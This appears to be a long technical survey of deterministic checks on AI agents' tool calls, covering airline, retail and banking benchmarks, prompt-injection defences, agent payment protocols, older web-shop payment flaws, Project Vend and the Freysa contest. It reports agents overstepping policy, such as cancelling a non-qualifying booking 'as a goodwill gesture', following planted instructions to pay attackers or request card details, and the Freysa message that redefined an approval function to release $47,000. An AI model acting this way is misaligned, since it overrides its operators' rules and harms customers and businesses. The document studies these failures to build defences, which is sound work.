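| Same | GPT-5, August 2025 | Airline, 50 × 1 | 68% → 70% | +2 (p = 1.00) |
| Yu and colleagues | gemma-4-26B, 2026 | Airline, 50 × 5 | 39.2% → 47.6% | +8.4 (−1.2 to 18.0) |
| Same | gemma-4-26B, 2026 | Retail, 114 × 4 | 52.4% → 50.2% | −2.2 (−7.9 to 3.5) |
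| Same | Llama-3.3-70B, December 2024 | Airline, 50 × 5 | 22.8% → 46.8% | +24.0 (significant) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Qwen3-235B, 2025 | Airline, 50 × 2 | 39% → 54% | +15 (4 to 26) |
| Same | Qwen3.6-35B, 2026 | Airline, 50 × 4 | 73.0% → 75.5% | +2.5 (−4.5 to 10.0) |
| Sankar and colleagues | Five Qwen models, 2026 | Three domains, × 1 | 72.7% → 70.9% | −1.8 (not significant) |

The gains vary partly because agents differ in how often they attempt a forbidden change. Reddy and colleagues express the gain as roughly the share of cases in which a gate acts, multiplied by the improvement in those cases. An agent that rarely breaks a rule, such as Qwen3.6-35B, therefore gains little. Newer models tend to break fewer rules, but the table doesn't show that gates have stopped helping them. GPT-5.2, the newest commercial model among these agents, gained ten points, while the older GPT-5 gained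 two in a different set-up with only one attempt per task.

The airline domain also favours gates. Kang and colleagues count 24 of its 50 tasks in which the agent should refuse the request and leave the database unchanged. An agent that never changed anything would therefore end with the right database in 48% of the tasks. Blocking a forbidden change in one of those 24 tasks can turn a failure into a success even if the agent does nothing else useful.

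In the most extreme case, Llama-3.3-70B made 413 changes in 250 conversations without a gate, 359 of them forbidden. With the gate it made 28 changes, and its success rate doubled to 46.8%, or 117 conversations. At least 89 of those successes therefore involved no change. An airline that loses money on wrong refunds would welcome this result, but it provides little evidence about whether the guarded agent could complete a booking for a customer entitled to one.

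A gate has less room to improve scores on the retail tasks, because the retail tools already check some of the rules. The main violation was a missing confirmation, which the benchmark can't detect by comparing databases, so a gate that requires confirmation can't raise the score and may lower it.

Researchers can also get a much larger gain by selecting the tasks. In the GPT-4o-mini experiment, the gain was 30.0 points on eight tasks chosen because they often provoke the relevant violations, compared with 12.4 on all 50. According to Yu and colleagues, FORGE reported a rise from 52 to 88 successes in 90 attempts on six selected airline and retail tasks. These figures suggest what a check can do for requests that often lead the agent to break a rule. An operator would need to know how common such requests are before expecting a similar improvement overall.

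Some of the remaining variation is due to chance, since the simulated customer and the agent can act differently each time. In the Qwen3-235B experiment, ten attempts that had succeeded without the gate failed with it, but the gate had refused nothing in six of them.

### Generated guard code and a model as verifier

The gates of Reddy and colleagues took a programmer time to write. A company with a long policy may want a language model to do this work instead, either by writing the checks in advance or by judging each call as it comes.

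Zwerdling and colleagues (2025) took the first approach, for an earlier version of the airline benchmark. According to Yu and colleagues, a language model in this system writes separate guard code for each tool. A model also writes examples of permitted and forbidden calls. The system turns these examples into tests and rewrites the code until it passes them. Another 61 hand-written tests measure the quality of the finished code, which runs without a model, so the same call and data always get the same answer. The automatic tests can miss errors, because a model that misreads a clause can make the same mistake in both the code and the examples.

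PolicyGuard, the checker by Kang and colleagues, uses the policy to draw up a checklist for each tool, and a model follows the checklist to make each decision. PolicyGuard can apply rules that depend on the conversation, but the model judges each case afresh and may be wrong.

Yu and colleagues built their own version of the PolicyGuard verifier and compared it with the NOMOS gate on the airline tasks. On single attempts, the two were almost equal (47.2% for the verifier, 47.6% for the gate). The verifier more often succeeded five times in a row (38.0% to 32.0%), but the difference could be due to chance. When the researchers switched the verifier to a model that ran on their own computers, its score for five in a row fell to 16.0%, significantly below the gate's. The verifier's performance therefore depends on its model. The verifier also adds a model call before every change.

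The developers of the rival system ran this comparison, using a version of PolicyGuard they rebuilt from its description. The comparison also leaves out Zwerdling and colleagues' code. Kang and colleagues ran that code as a baseline, but Yu and colleagues note that nobody has compared it with the NOMOS gate in the same set-up.

The NOMOS experiments show that generated rules can fail badly if nobody checks them. The model turned a clause requiring a retail agent to authenticate the customer first into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer had been authenticated. That included the two lookups that authenticate her, so no conversation could have got past the first step. When Yu and colleagues switched off all their automatic checks, eight of the 14 resulting airline rules and three of the five retail rules could not work. A stronger commercial model made some of the same mistakes.

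Other faulty rules run without errors but have the wrong meaning. The telecom policy requires the agent to check that a bill is overdue before sending a payment request. The program turned this into the opposite rule, which bans payment requests while a bill is overdue. Yu and colleagues caught the error by applying the rule to old conversations recorded without a gate. It would have refused 47 of the 49 payment requests in successful conversations. An operator can run this test before deployment because guard code and fixed rules give the same result on a recorded call as on a live one. The test is less reliable for a model verifier, which may decide differently on the same call next time.

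For a policy like the airline's, it makes sense to use code for the rules that can be checked from the database alone, and a model verifier for those that depend on the conversation. A mistake by the verifier then can't lead to a refund that the flight table shows isn't allowed.

### After a refusal

When an action was blocked in these experiments, the agent usually received an error message giving the reason. Hong and colleagues read their transcripts and concluded that this message often led the agent to a safer alternative. Reddy and colleagues point out that their own experiment can't separate the benefit of the block from the benefit of the message.

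LeanGuard provides the most direct test. Sankar and colleagues compared bare refusals, stating only that the call did not run, with refusals that included the broken rule and a hint. Agents recovered 34 actions after bare refusals and 48 after explained ones, and they repeated blocked calls less often when given explanations. The effect on task success varied between models.

| Model | No guard | Bare refusal | Explained refusal |
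|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 48.9% | 41.4% | 45.3% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 68.3% | 66.9% | 72.7% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 83.8% | 79.5% | 82.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 84.9% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 77.7% | 75.9% | 71.2% |

Adding an explanation to a refusal raised success by two to six points for the four smaller models but lowered it by almost five points for the largest. Each model attempted each task only once per condition, so some of these differences may be noise. Bare refusals lowered success for every model, so operators have good reason to include an explanation even though its benefit is uncertain.

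Software can also search for the correction. LeanGuard's repair search found a permitted call for 88 of 252 recorded refusals. In the other 164 cases, none of the edits it was allowed to try produced a permitted call. Other edits might have worked, but in many of these cases the agent probably needed to ask the customer a question or decline the request, which a search over arguments cannot do.

Some agents don't change course after a refusal. In task 39 of the airline set, the gate kept refusing GPT-4o-mini's calls, and the agent failed all five attempts. The gate protected the database, but a real customer would have waited for nothing. The software could stop the agent after two or three refusals for the same reason and transfer the customer to an employee.

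Repetition is more harmful when the gate eventually allows the call. Zhang and colleagues tested this with a refusal that the agent could override by sending the same call again. The agent received 30 of these refusals and repeated the call nine times. Eight of the repeated calls made a change that the policy forbids, including six cancellations. In one conversation, the agent acknowledged that the booking did not qualify, then cancelled it anyway "as a goodwill gesture" because the customer said that a colleague had promised it. An override is useful when the rule may be wrong, but these results suggest that an employee, not the agent, should decide when to use it.

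The customer also needs to hear about the refusal. In Zhang and colleagues' simulated projects, where an agent carries out the steps of a plan on request, the gate at first reported a refused step only on the next turn, after the agent had already replied. With Qwen3.6-35B, 70 of 86 refused steps looked finished to the user. When the gate reported the refusal within the same turn, none of 89 refused steps did, and the success rate did not change. A refund tool can do the same by returning the refusal as the result of the call, before the model writes to the customer.

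## Experiments with false claims and planted instructions

### A customer who lies about a booking

Reddy and colleagues ran task 48 of the airline set, the one with the false booking time, on GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 in several configurations. The agent got it right in all 16 runs with the gates and in at most one of 16 without them.

The cancellation gate takes the booking time from the reservation, so the customer's story doesn't affect its decision. The right outcome is that nothing changes, so a gate can produce it without the agent's help. The result confirms that the gate works on the kind of lie it can check, but one task can't show how agents handle lies in general. A customer with travel insurance who invented an illness could get past any gate that reads only the booking.

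A better prompt would not completely close the gap. The operator writes the prompt before the conversation starts, so it can include the 24-hour rule but not the time this customer booked. Even with an instruction to trust the reservation over the customer, the agent still has to look up the booking time, compare it with the current time, and act on the result while the customer disputes it. The prompt makes the agent more likely to take each of these steps, but the gate performs them every time.

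In *AgentPolicyForge*, Shang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested how well a policy in the prompt prevents forbidden calls when requests are designed to produce them. Their agent, Claude Sonnet 5, worked in simulated business software. Without the policy, it made a forbidden call in more than 98% of these cases, as expected, because the researchers had built the test from calls that an agent without the policy had made. With the policy, the rate fell to 14.8% in one group of scenarios and 13.2% in another, and the agent refused about 9% of legitimate requests.

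The prompt prevented most violations, but a dishonest customer can open a new chat and try again. At a rate of 14%, about one in seven independent attempts would succeed. Shang and colleagues also trained a separate model to judge each call, which reduced the rate to about 8%. They recommend a trained model for policies that nobody has turned into code, and note that where complete executable checks exist, an operator can use them directly.

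### Planted instructions in banking tasks

AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection, hides an attacker's instructions in the output of the agent's tools and then checks whether the attack succeeded. Its banking part combines 16 user tasks with nine attack goals, seven of which require a payment to the attacker.

Yu and colleagues ran all 144 combinations twice with the open model Gemma-4-26B as the agent, and ran each user task three times without an attack. They compared their NOMOS gate with three defences that come with AgentDojo:

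- marking untrusted text in the prompt;
- repeating the user's request after each tool result;
- having a model select in advance which tools the task needs.

They also ran Progent, in which a language model writes a set of permissions for each user request and code then enforces them.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | User tasks completed under attack | User tasks completed without an attack |
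|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.5% | 64.9% | 79.2% |
| Marking untrusted text | 36.5% | 66.0% | 77.1% |
| Repeating the request | 31.9% | 66.0% | 83.3% |
| Selecting tools in advance | 11.8% | 49.7% | 58.3% |
| Progent | 5.6% | 52.1% | 62.5% |
| NOMOS gate | 0.0% | 67.4% | 70.8% |

Marking the text and repeating the request had few drawbacks, but about a third of the attacks still succeeded because the agent could make the same calls as before. In a much smaller test by Palumbo and colleagues, an agent running on GPT-4.1-mini emailed secret plans to the attacker in all five trials, even though its prompt prohibited leaking data. Selecting tools in advance restricts the agent, but it also removes tools needed for the user's task.

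The gate kept attack success at 0% even though the agent sometimes acted on the planted text. In 122 of the 288 attacked conversations, the agent made a call that contained the attacker's account number or password, and the gate blocked every one. The same rules also reduced attack success from 44.1% to zero with a different agent model, Llama-3.3-70B.

Without an attack, the drop from 79.2% to 70.8% was four fewer successes in 48 runs. The uncertainty interval runs from a loss of 20.8 points to a gain of 2.1, so the true drop could be zero or more than twice the measured one. The gate refused only three calls in these runs, and one of them was a refund the agent was about to send to the wrong account, so at least part of the drop must be due to chance.

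### Where the payee's account number came from

The most important NOMOS rule for the bank allows payments only to a payee whom the user has named or who appears in the account's transaction history. The gate gathers these facts from the user's messages and from fields in tool results, never from the agent's statements. An account number that appears only in planted text satisfies neither condition. The gate doesn't have to recognise the text as an attack, so rewording the instruction doesn't help the attacker.

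The same rule explains two of the three refusals in the runs without an attack. Both occurred in a task where the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved as a file, and the payee's account number appears only in that file. The bill was genuine, but an attacker who could alter the file could replace the number, and the gate had no record to tell the real number from a false one, so refusing was correct under the bank's policy.

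A bank that wanted to allow such payments could have ordinary software show the new payee on a confirmation screen, and treat the user's approval as naming the payee. This would protect only users who could recognise a wrong account number, so it would be better for the bank to check the number against an independent record of the company's account.

Progent has the opposite problem with such tasks. Of its 16 failures, 12 came from two requests to pay a bill and the other four from requests to send a refund. None of these requests named the recipient's account, so permissions based on the request alone couldn't limit where the money went, and Progent accepted the attacker's account number. In the same four tasks, the NOMOS gate refused every call that would have paid the attacker.

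NOMOS's developers ran this comparison, and they could reproduce only the version of Progent in which a model writes the permissions. They also used Gemma-4-26B to write those permissions. Progent's developers report much better results on AgentDojo as a whole, where attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% with model-written permissions and to zero with hand-written ones, as cited by Yu and colleagues. The difference between the two systems on tasks without an attack, 70.8% against 62.5%, could also be due to chance.

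### The cost of distrusting text

A stricter defence would block every important action once the agent has read anything untrusted. Palumbo and colleagues used FORGE to compare such a policy, from the FIDES system, with one that examines the arguments of each call. The second policy allows an action if the user asked for its effect and its target came from an acceptable source, even after the agent has read an attacker's document.

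They tested both policies on all four parts of AgentDojo, which cover banking, workplace chat, travel and office work. The agent ran on GPT-4o. Each of the five rounds contained 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacks. In the runs below, the software also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Policy in FORGE | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% |
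| Block actions after untrusted text | 0.6% | 33.2% |
| Check the origin of arguments | 0.9% | 62.5% |

Checking arguments gave almost the same protection as blocking actions and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. Task completion was still 21 points lower than with no policy.

The same account number can deserve different treatment depending on where it came from. If it came from the bank's list of past payments, the checking tool can use it as evidence, because the operator keeps that record. If it came from an email, a web page or a bill, somebody else wrote it, even if the agent read it with one of the bank's own tools. The checking tool should then treat the number only as a proposal that needs support from the user or from a record.

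The more often ordinary tasks use values from other people's text, the more the gate lowers success on them. In the experiments by Yu and colleagues, success fell by 5 points in travel and 8 in banking, but by as much as 76 elsewhere in AgentDojo. They attribute nearly all of the loss to tasks in which the agent has to act on a target it finds by reading.

The workplace chat results show the trade-off within a single set of tasks. In an early version of the rules, the payee check looked for an argument called "recipient", which the chat tools don't have, so the check never applied. Attackers got a harmful call through in 15 of 105 cases. After the compiler corrected the rule to cover the chat tools' actual arguments, no harmful call got through, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 57.1% to 14.3%. An operator whose agent mainly acts on instructions found in messages may find such a rule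 too restrictive and need to require human approval for those actions instead.

### Payments that the rule allows

In 8 of the 288 attacked banking conversations with the NOMOS gate, the agent followed a planted instruction to make a payment, but sent the money to a payee in the user's transaction history instead of the attacker. These payments totaled $710. Llama-3.3-70B made such payments in 11 of 140 conversations, totaling $41,250. Four of them, totaling $40,000, occurred during a task in which the user had only asked a question.

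The payee rule allows all of these payments. NOMOS also had a rule against changes that the user didn't request, but its code counted any payment to a known payee as requested. Yu and colleagues say that closing the gap would require checking that the user requested each particular payment, which they haven't tested. LeanGuard's stored approvals work this way.

AgentDojo didn't count the diverted payments as successful attacks because the attacker received nothing, but the user still lost control of the money. The benchmark can also overcount successful attacks. In the workplace chat tasks with Llama-3.3-70B, it recorded 11 even though the gate had refused every harmful call, because the scoring program for that attack goal checked attempted calls. An operator who wants to know what a defence prevents should therefore compare the records before and after each attack and look for all changes,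 including those the attacker didn't ask for.

A transaction history is also weaker evidence if outsiders can add to it. Suppose the history includes incoming payments and the rule accepts anyone listed there. An attacker could then become a known payee by sending the user a small sum. The bank's record would be accurate, but it would show only that one account had once paid the other. A safer rule would accept only payees the user has approved or paid before, not counting payments an agent made on its own.

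Checking who receives something doesn't establish that the contents are appropriate. In one travel task, the user named an email address in the request, and planted text led the agent to send the user's passport and credit card numbers there. The email didn't violate the written policy, which prohibited sending these details only if the user hadn't named the address, so the gate didn't flag it.

A match with the user's words can also be a coincidence. In two of the office tasks, the user's request contained a numbered list, and the gate matched the numbers 1 and 2 to the files with those identifiers. It then allowed the agent to delete both files on an attacker's instructions. Short identifiers make this mistake more likely, so a file-deletion tool should require the user to select the file on a screen or at least give its full name.

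### An agent with no permission to write

Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on seven of the 14 domains in DTap. The tests included direct attacks, in which a dishonest user's message contains the harmful instruction, and indirect attacks, in which the instruction is planted in text that comes through a tool. They used the same five Qwen models as agents that they had used in the τ²-bench experiment.

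The agent could read public data and the customer's own records, but the researchers issued none of the permissions and confirmations that LeanGuard requires before a sensitive change.

| Domain | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with LeanGuard | Direct attacks that succeeded | Indirect attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% | 13.0% → 1.2% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% | 20.9% → 10.8% |
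| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% | 19.8% → 9.7% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% | 27.6% → 0.0% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% | 41.2% → 2.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% | 4.6% → 0.0% |
| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | – | 5.3% → 0.0% |
| All seven | 53.1% → 12.5% | 57.9% → 5.9% | 22.3% → 3.8% |

With LeanGuard, direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. The agents failed 1,918 ordinary cases that they had solved without LeanGuard. In 992 of these, LeanGuard first intervened by blocking the registration of a patient, and in another 810 by blocking some other change for which the agent had no permission or approval. The agents could therefore change almost nothing in travel and finance, which is why the rate of direct attacks there was zero.

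In telecom, the agents completed as many ordinary tasks as before, while direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%. Sankar and colleagues conclude that protection need not reduce usefulness. That is true for telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change the records. But it doesn't show that LeanGuard can tell a legitimate change from an attacker's, since it had no permissions or confirmations it could use to approve a change. A simpler lesson for operators is that an agent that only answers questions shouldn't have tools that change anything.

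To test whether LeanGuard can separate the changes that ordinary tasks need from those that attacks try to cause, the researchers would have to issue permissions for the ordinary changes and then repeat the attacks. LeanGuard had little effect on task success on τ²-bench, where customers could confirm changes, but those customers weren't attackers. No experiment has measured both task success and resistance to attacks with the same permissions.

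The percentages also exclude conversations that received no score, about 10% of those without LeanGuard and 14% of those with it. Most went unscored because they grew too long for the model or because the benchmark's judge failed. Unscored conversations are especially common in the medical and customer service domains, so the figures there are less certain than those for finance or law.

### Harm in the reply

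With LeanGuard in place, 289 attacks on DTap still succeeded. LeanGuard allowed no changes to records in these conversations: it allowed no tool calls in 158 of them and only reading in the other 131. The harm came from what the agent wrote to the user, such as a wrong amount for a bill, a false account of company policy, or a request for passport or card details under a pretext.

Some of the customer service and travel attacks need only a harmful reply, and their success rate fell only from 41.0% to 30.2%. The medical results show a similar split. Under direct attack, LeanGuard cut the success rate to zero for three kinds of attack, all of which need a tool call, such as ordering unnecessary tests. The other five kinds still succeeded 21% to 37% of the time. They include advice that ignores a patient's allergy, which can do harm without changing a record.

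Palumbo and colleagues found the same limit with FORGE. When they stopped counting blocked calls as successful attacks, the success rate with the argument policy fell from 0.9% to 0.2%. The remaining successful attacks were in the agent's final reply, which FORGE did not check in that experiment. LeanGuard's theorem doesn't cover replies either, because it applies only to tool calls.

An operator can reduce some of this harm by sending important facts directly to the customer instead of through the model. A telecom company's billing software, for example, could display the amount due beside the chat, so that a customer would notice if the agent gave a different figure. The operator can also limit the data that the tools return. An agent that answers questions about flight times doesn't need a passport number, and it can't reveal one if its tools never provide it.

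Neither measure helps when planted text leads the agent to ask the customer for information. If the agent requests a card number "to verify the booking", the customer may type it into the chat without the agent using any tool. The company would have to check the agent's messages before sending them, using fixed rules for obvious cases such as requests for card details and a second model for the rest. The second model could make mistakes, and an attacker could try to influence it through the same text.

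## Payment systems, published guidance and incidents

Online shops faced the problem of unchecked arguments long before AI agents began buying things. When a shop uses an outside payment service such as PayPal, the shop knows what the order costs and the payment service knows what the buyer paid, but neither sees both. Some of the information they exchange travels through the buyer's browser, where a dishonest buyer can change it.

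### Web shops and the buyer's browser

*How to Shop for Free Online* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) examined how two popular shop programs, NopCommerce and Interspire, worked with PayPal, Amazon Payments and Google Checkout. It first defined when a shop may mark an item as paid. The shop must own the item, and the payment must go from this buyer to this shop, be for this purchase, cover only one item, and equal the price.

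NopCommerce's connection to PayPal didn't enforce the last condition. The shop stored each order with its price, then sent the order number and price to PayPal through the buyer's browser. After the buyer paid, the shop retrieved the payment details directly from PayPal, found the order by its number, checked that it was unpaid, and marked it as paid without comparing the amount PayPal reported with the price in its own database. In the researchers' test shop, a buyer paid $1.76 for an item priced at $17.76, and the shop's invoice still showed a payment of $17.76.

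The shop had both figures, one of them from a reliable source, but did not compare them. A certificate tool would make the same mistake if it looked up the flight status and then paid without using the answer. The researchers found several other missing comparisons.

| Shop program and payment method | What a dishonest buyer could do | Comparison the shop left out |
|---|---|---|
| NopCommerce, PayPal Standard | Pay less than the price | Amount paid with the order's price |
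| NopCommerce, Amazon Simple Pay | Pay a seller account of their own | Payee with the shop's own account |
| Interspire, PayPal Express | Pay for a cheap order and receive an expensive one | Order paid for with the order marked as paid |
| Interspire, Google Checkout | Add items to the basket after starting to pay | Basket paid for with the basket delivered |

In the Amazon example, the shop had verified Amazon's signature on the payment notice. The notice was genuine, but it described a payment to a different seller.

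Interspire's PayPal Standard code came closer to a full check. When it received a payment notice, it confirmed that the order was unpaid, that the money had gone to the shop, and that the amount matched the order. But if the notice contained no order number, the code took the number from a cookie in the buyer's browser. The buyer could therefore choose which order the notice was checked against, and use one notice for any number of orders with the same price.

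Wang and colleagues also tested these flaws on real shops, with advice from a lawyer, and then cancelled the orders, returned the goods or paid what they owed. They placed at least eight orders, and only one shop noticed a problem, a payment that was $9.74 short. When they told the retailer Buy.com that they hadn't paid for a $5.99 item, it replied that its records showed they had.

The companies fixed all the flaws the researchers reported. Because the researchers chose which programs and shops to test, their results don't show how common such flaws were. The researchers also ran an automatic verifier on a model of Interspire's checkout. It found every flaw they had identified in the source code and some new ones, but it couldn't rule out attacks that used longer sequences of requests.

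The shop can fix this by checking the payee, order and amount against its own records before it releases the goods. A re-verifying tool checks a model's arguments in the same way. The shop has an advantage because the payment service keeps a separate record of the payment, while an airline deciding on Kim's certificate may have only its own flight table.

### Prices in the Agentic Commerce Protocol

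Stripe, OpenAI and Meta created the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), an open standard for purchases by AI agents, according to Stripe's *Agentic Commerce Protocol*. The protocol keeps prices out of the agent's requests. Under OpenAI's *Agentic Checkout Spec*, the agent's side opens a checkout by sending product identifiers and quantities, and a delivery address if it has one. The merchant returns the prices, taxes, delivery options and total.

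In an example from the Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Getting started for Sellers*, the goods and tax come to $65.40. The agent selects standard delivery by sending only the identifier `ship_std`, and the seller calculates a new total of $70.85. The agent then completes the purchase by sending a payment token, again without a total. OpenAI's *Agentic commerce in production* includes a pre-launch test that the total changes correctly when the buyer picks a different delivery option.

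This resembles the version of the certificate tool that takes no amount, where the customer might have seen a different figure in the model's messages. ACP reduces this risk because the merchant returns the whole basket after every change, and OpenAI's interface shows it to the buyer before she clicks "Buy". She could still miss a difference between the screen and the model's earlier messages.

The payment token protects the buyer. As OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec* describes, OpenAI sends the buyer's card details and an allowance to the merchant's payment provider, which returns the token. Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* lists what the allowance must contain:

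- a reason, for which the only permitted value is one-time use;
- a maximum amount and its currency;
- the merchant and the checkout session;
- an expiry time.

The payment provider enforces the spending limit, according to Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture*. If the allowance is $70.85 and the merchant tries to charge $90, the provider should refuse. If a faulty agent sets the allowance at $10, the merchant's charge of $70.85 should fail. A merchant that charges its own total and waits for the result before shipping would therefore not send out the goods for $10, which makes the underpayment that NopCommerce allowed much harder to repeat.

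The allowance identifies a checkout session but doesn't list the goods, and the merchant keeps the session's contents. If the merchant's system replaced the headphones in the basket with a cheaper pair, the token would still cover the charge. A dispute about what the buyer had agreed to would then depend on the records OpenAI and the merchant each kept.

ACP's rules also give little indication of how often agents buy things this way. OpenAI offers checkout inside ChatGPT to selected marketplace partners in beta, and recommends that most plugin developers send buyers to the merchant's own website to pay.

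### Signed mandates in the Agent Payments Protocol

Google developed the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) and contributed it in April 2026 to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets authentication standards (Help Net Security, *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue*, 2026). The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that the current version, 0.2, is a pre-release.

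AP2 fills the gap in ACP's token by binding the buyer's approval to the contents of the order. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant puts the order into a data package *J* and signs it. Software then computes a hash of the package, *H*(*J*), which is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the contents. The buyer signs two approvals, called mandates. The checkout mandate covers what she is buying and contains the hash, and the payment mandate covers the payment and refers to the same hash. Before completing the order, the merchant checks that

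*H*(the package it sent) = the hash in the checkout mandate.

If the agent changes the price by a cent or swaps a product, the two sides no longer match. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* (2026), part of a compatible standard for online shopping, requires the mandate to contain the merchant's full signed reply, so the signature on the mandate also covers the merchant's signature. According to AP2, the merchant also compares the mandate with the current basket, which would catch the change that Interspire missed with Google Checkout.

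AP2 treats the shopping agent as a possible attacker and requires all validation to run in deterministic code, even at a company that uses a language model to communicate. The screen where the buyer approves a purchase can't depend on a language model either, which rules out a confirmation page written by the model.

In AP2's autonomous mode, an agent can make a purchase without the buyer present. She signs a set of limits in advance, and the agent later signs the order with its own key. The merchant and the payment companies check that the order falls within her limits. She can restrict the merchants and products in the *Checkout Mandate*, and set a price range and a total budget, among other limits, in the *Payment Mandate*.

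| | ACP | AP2, buyer present | AP2, buyer absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the goods | Buyer and agent | Buyer and agent | Agent, within the buyer's limits |
| Who sets price, tax and delivery cost | Merchant | Merchant | Merchant |
| What the buyer's approval covers | A maximum charge by one merchant in one session | One exact order and its payment | Any order within the limits |
| Who checks it | Payment provider | Merchant and payment companies | Merchant and payment companies |

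The autonomous mode is somewhat less precise. If a buyer allows up to $150 for headphones from either of two shops, an agent that pays $149 for a poor pair has complied. An instruction planted on a product page could lead the agent to choose that pair, and every signature would still be valid.

Limits are also harder to enforce across several purchases. The agent must not use the same advance approval for a second order unless the first merchant has rejected it. But a merchant sees only its own order, so it can't tell whether the agent has placed another one elsewhere. AP2's *Implementation Considerations* suggests having deterministic code check each order before the agent's key signs it. That code could keep a complete list of earlier orders, but only if the model has no other way to use the key. Surapani and colleagues list limiting the combined effect of many actions among the main unsolved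 problems in agent authorisation.

A signature shows who approved an order and what it contained, but not whether the contents were right. If a merchant's price list has an error, the merchant will sign the wrong price and the hashes will match. The protocols also concern purchases, and OpenAI's payment specification leaves refunds to the merchant. Kim's signed order would prove that she bought a ticket to Charlotte, but the airline would still have to look up the flight to decide whether she is owed $200.

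### A cap on the amount and a lookup of what is owed

General guidance for developers consistently advises against letting the model decide whether its own action is allowed. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, advises developers to put authorisation in the system that carries out the action. It cites complete mediation, the principle that every request must be checked. This advice appears under "excessive agency" in its 2025 list of risks for language-model applications. The Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, requires servers to validate all tool inputs and control access. OpenAI tells developers of ChatGPT apps to validate inputs on the server even when the model supplied them.

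A server that only confirms that `amount` is a positive number has validated its input, but it wouldn't stop a false claim.

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which sells a gateway for agents' tool calls, recommends several layers of checks in *AGENTSEC02-BP02 Validate tool inputs and outputs*. The first restricts the model's output to the correct format. The second runs in or just before the tool's own code and handles values the model can't know and constraints that depend on outside data, so a lookup of what a customer is owed belongs there. The gateway adds rules on the arguments, such as a maximum payment. But none of the nine implementation steps calls for comparing an argument with a business record, so a team could complete them all and still have a refund tool that approves refunds customers aren't owed.

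The difference is easy to see with the certificate tool. Let *a* be the amount the model requests, *L* the gateway's limit, and *d* the amount due according to the records, which is zero if the airline owes nothing. The two rules are:

- cap: allow the call if *a* ≤ *L*;
- lookup: allow the call if *d* > 0 and *a* = *d*.

Under the cap, one call can overpay by up to *L* − *d*. With a limit of $500, all three of Kim's requests go through, and the airline pays $800 when it owes $200. A limit of $200 stops the $400 request but still allows the false claim and the repeated one.

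The airline can't solve this with a better limit. A family of six on a cancelled flight is due a $600 certificate, and any limit that allows it also allows a $600 certificate for a passenger travelling alone whose flight left on time.

A cap is still useful alongside a lookup because it needs no access to the flight table and limits the loss if the table or the tool's code is wrong. If an employee enters 60 passengers instead of six, the lookup calculates $6,000, and a $1,000 cap stops the payment. The operator can have a person review the few legitimate requests above the limit.

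Gateway rules can also do more than compare a number with a limit. In an example from AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, a clinician may reschedule appointments only for her own patients. The gateway can take her role from the login, which the model can't alter. It also needs a reliable source for which patients are hers. If the model supplies that information as an argument, the rule has the same weakness as `customer_confirmed = true`.

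AWS also recommends running new gateway rules in a mode that only logs their decisions. Before a rule affects any customers, an operator can see which real calls it would have refused.

AWS advises developers to return error messages that give the category of failure without internal details. A refund tool can follow this advice and still show the amount due, once it has checked that the customer owns the booking.

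### Project Vend

In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose products, set prices and dealt with customers over Slack. According to Anthropic's report on the first phase of Project Vend, customers talked it into issuing many discount codes and lowering prices it had already quoted. It gave some items away, including a tungsten cube, and sold others for less than they cost. For a time it also told customers to send payments to an account that didn't exist.

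A lookup would have prevented some of these losses. A sales tool that read each item's purchase cost could have refused a price below it, and ordinary software could have supplied the correct payment account. The discounts would have been harder to prevent, because setting prices was part of the agent's job and no written policy defined who qualified for a discount, so a tool would have had nothing to check a customer's claim against. A list of valid codes that the agent couldn't edit would have made the same persuasion much less effective.

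For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a customer database and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. It also made the agent follow procedures, such as researching a product's price and delivery time before quoting them. Anthropic considered this one of the most effective changes. The change made quotes higher and delivery estimates longer, but more realistic.

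Anthropic also added a second agent as the shop's chief executive. Discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. The second agent approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. Approval from another model is a poor substitute for a record, especially when both models receive much the same information. An operator should also track all the ways an agent can give money away, since limiting only discounts may shift the loss to refunds.

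The shop did better financially in the second phase, but Anthropic had changed the models, tools and instructions together, so the improvement can't be credited to the procedures alone. The customers were mostly Anthropic employees, many of whom enjoyed testing the agent, so their success rate is little evidence of how often ordinary customers would try the same thing.

### The Freysa contest

Freysa was a public contest in November 2024 in which an AI agent controlled a pool of cryptocurrency. The agent had instructions never to give the money away. Anyone could pay a fee to send it a message, and most of each fee went into the pool. Whoever persuaded the agent to release the money would win it. The agent could call one function to approve a transfer and another to reject it.

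The first 481 messages failed. The sender of the 482nd claimed to start a new session, redefined the approval function as the one for accepting incoming money, and offered a $100 contribution to the pool. The agent called the function to accept the contribution, and the software transferred the whole pool, worth about $47,000, to the sender.

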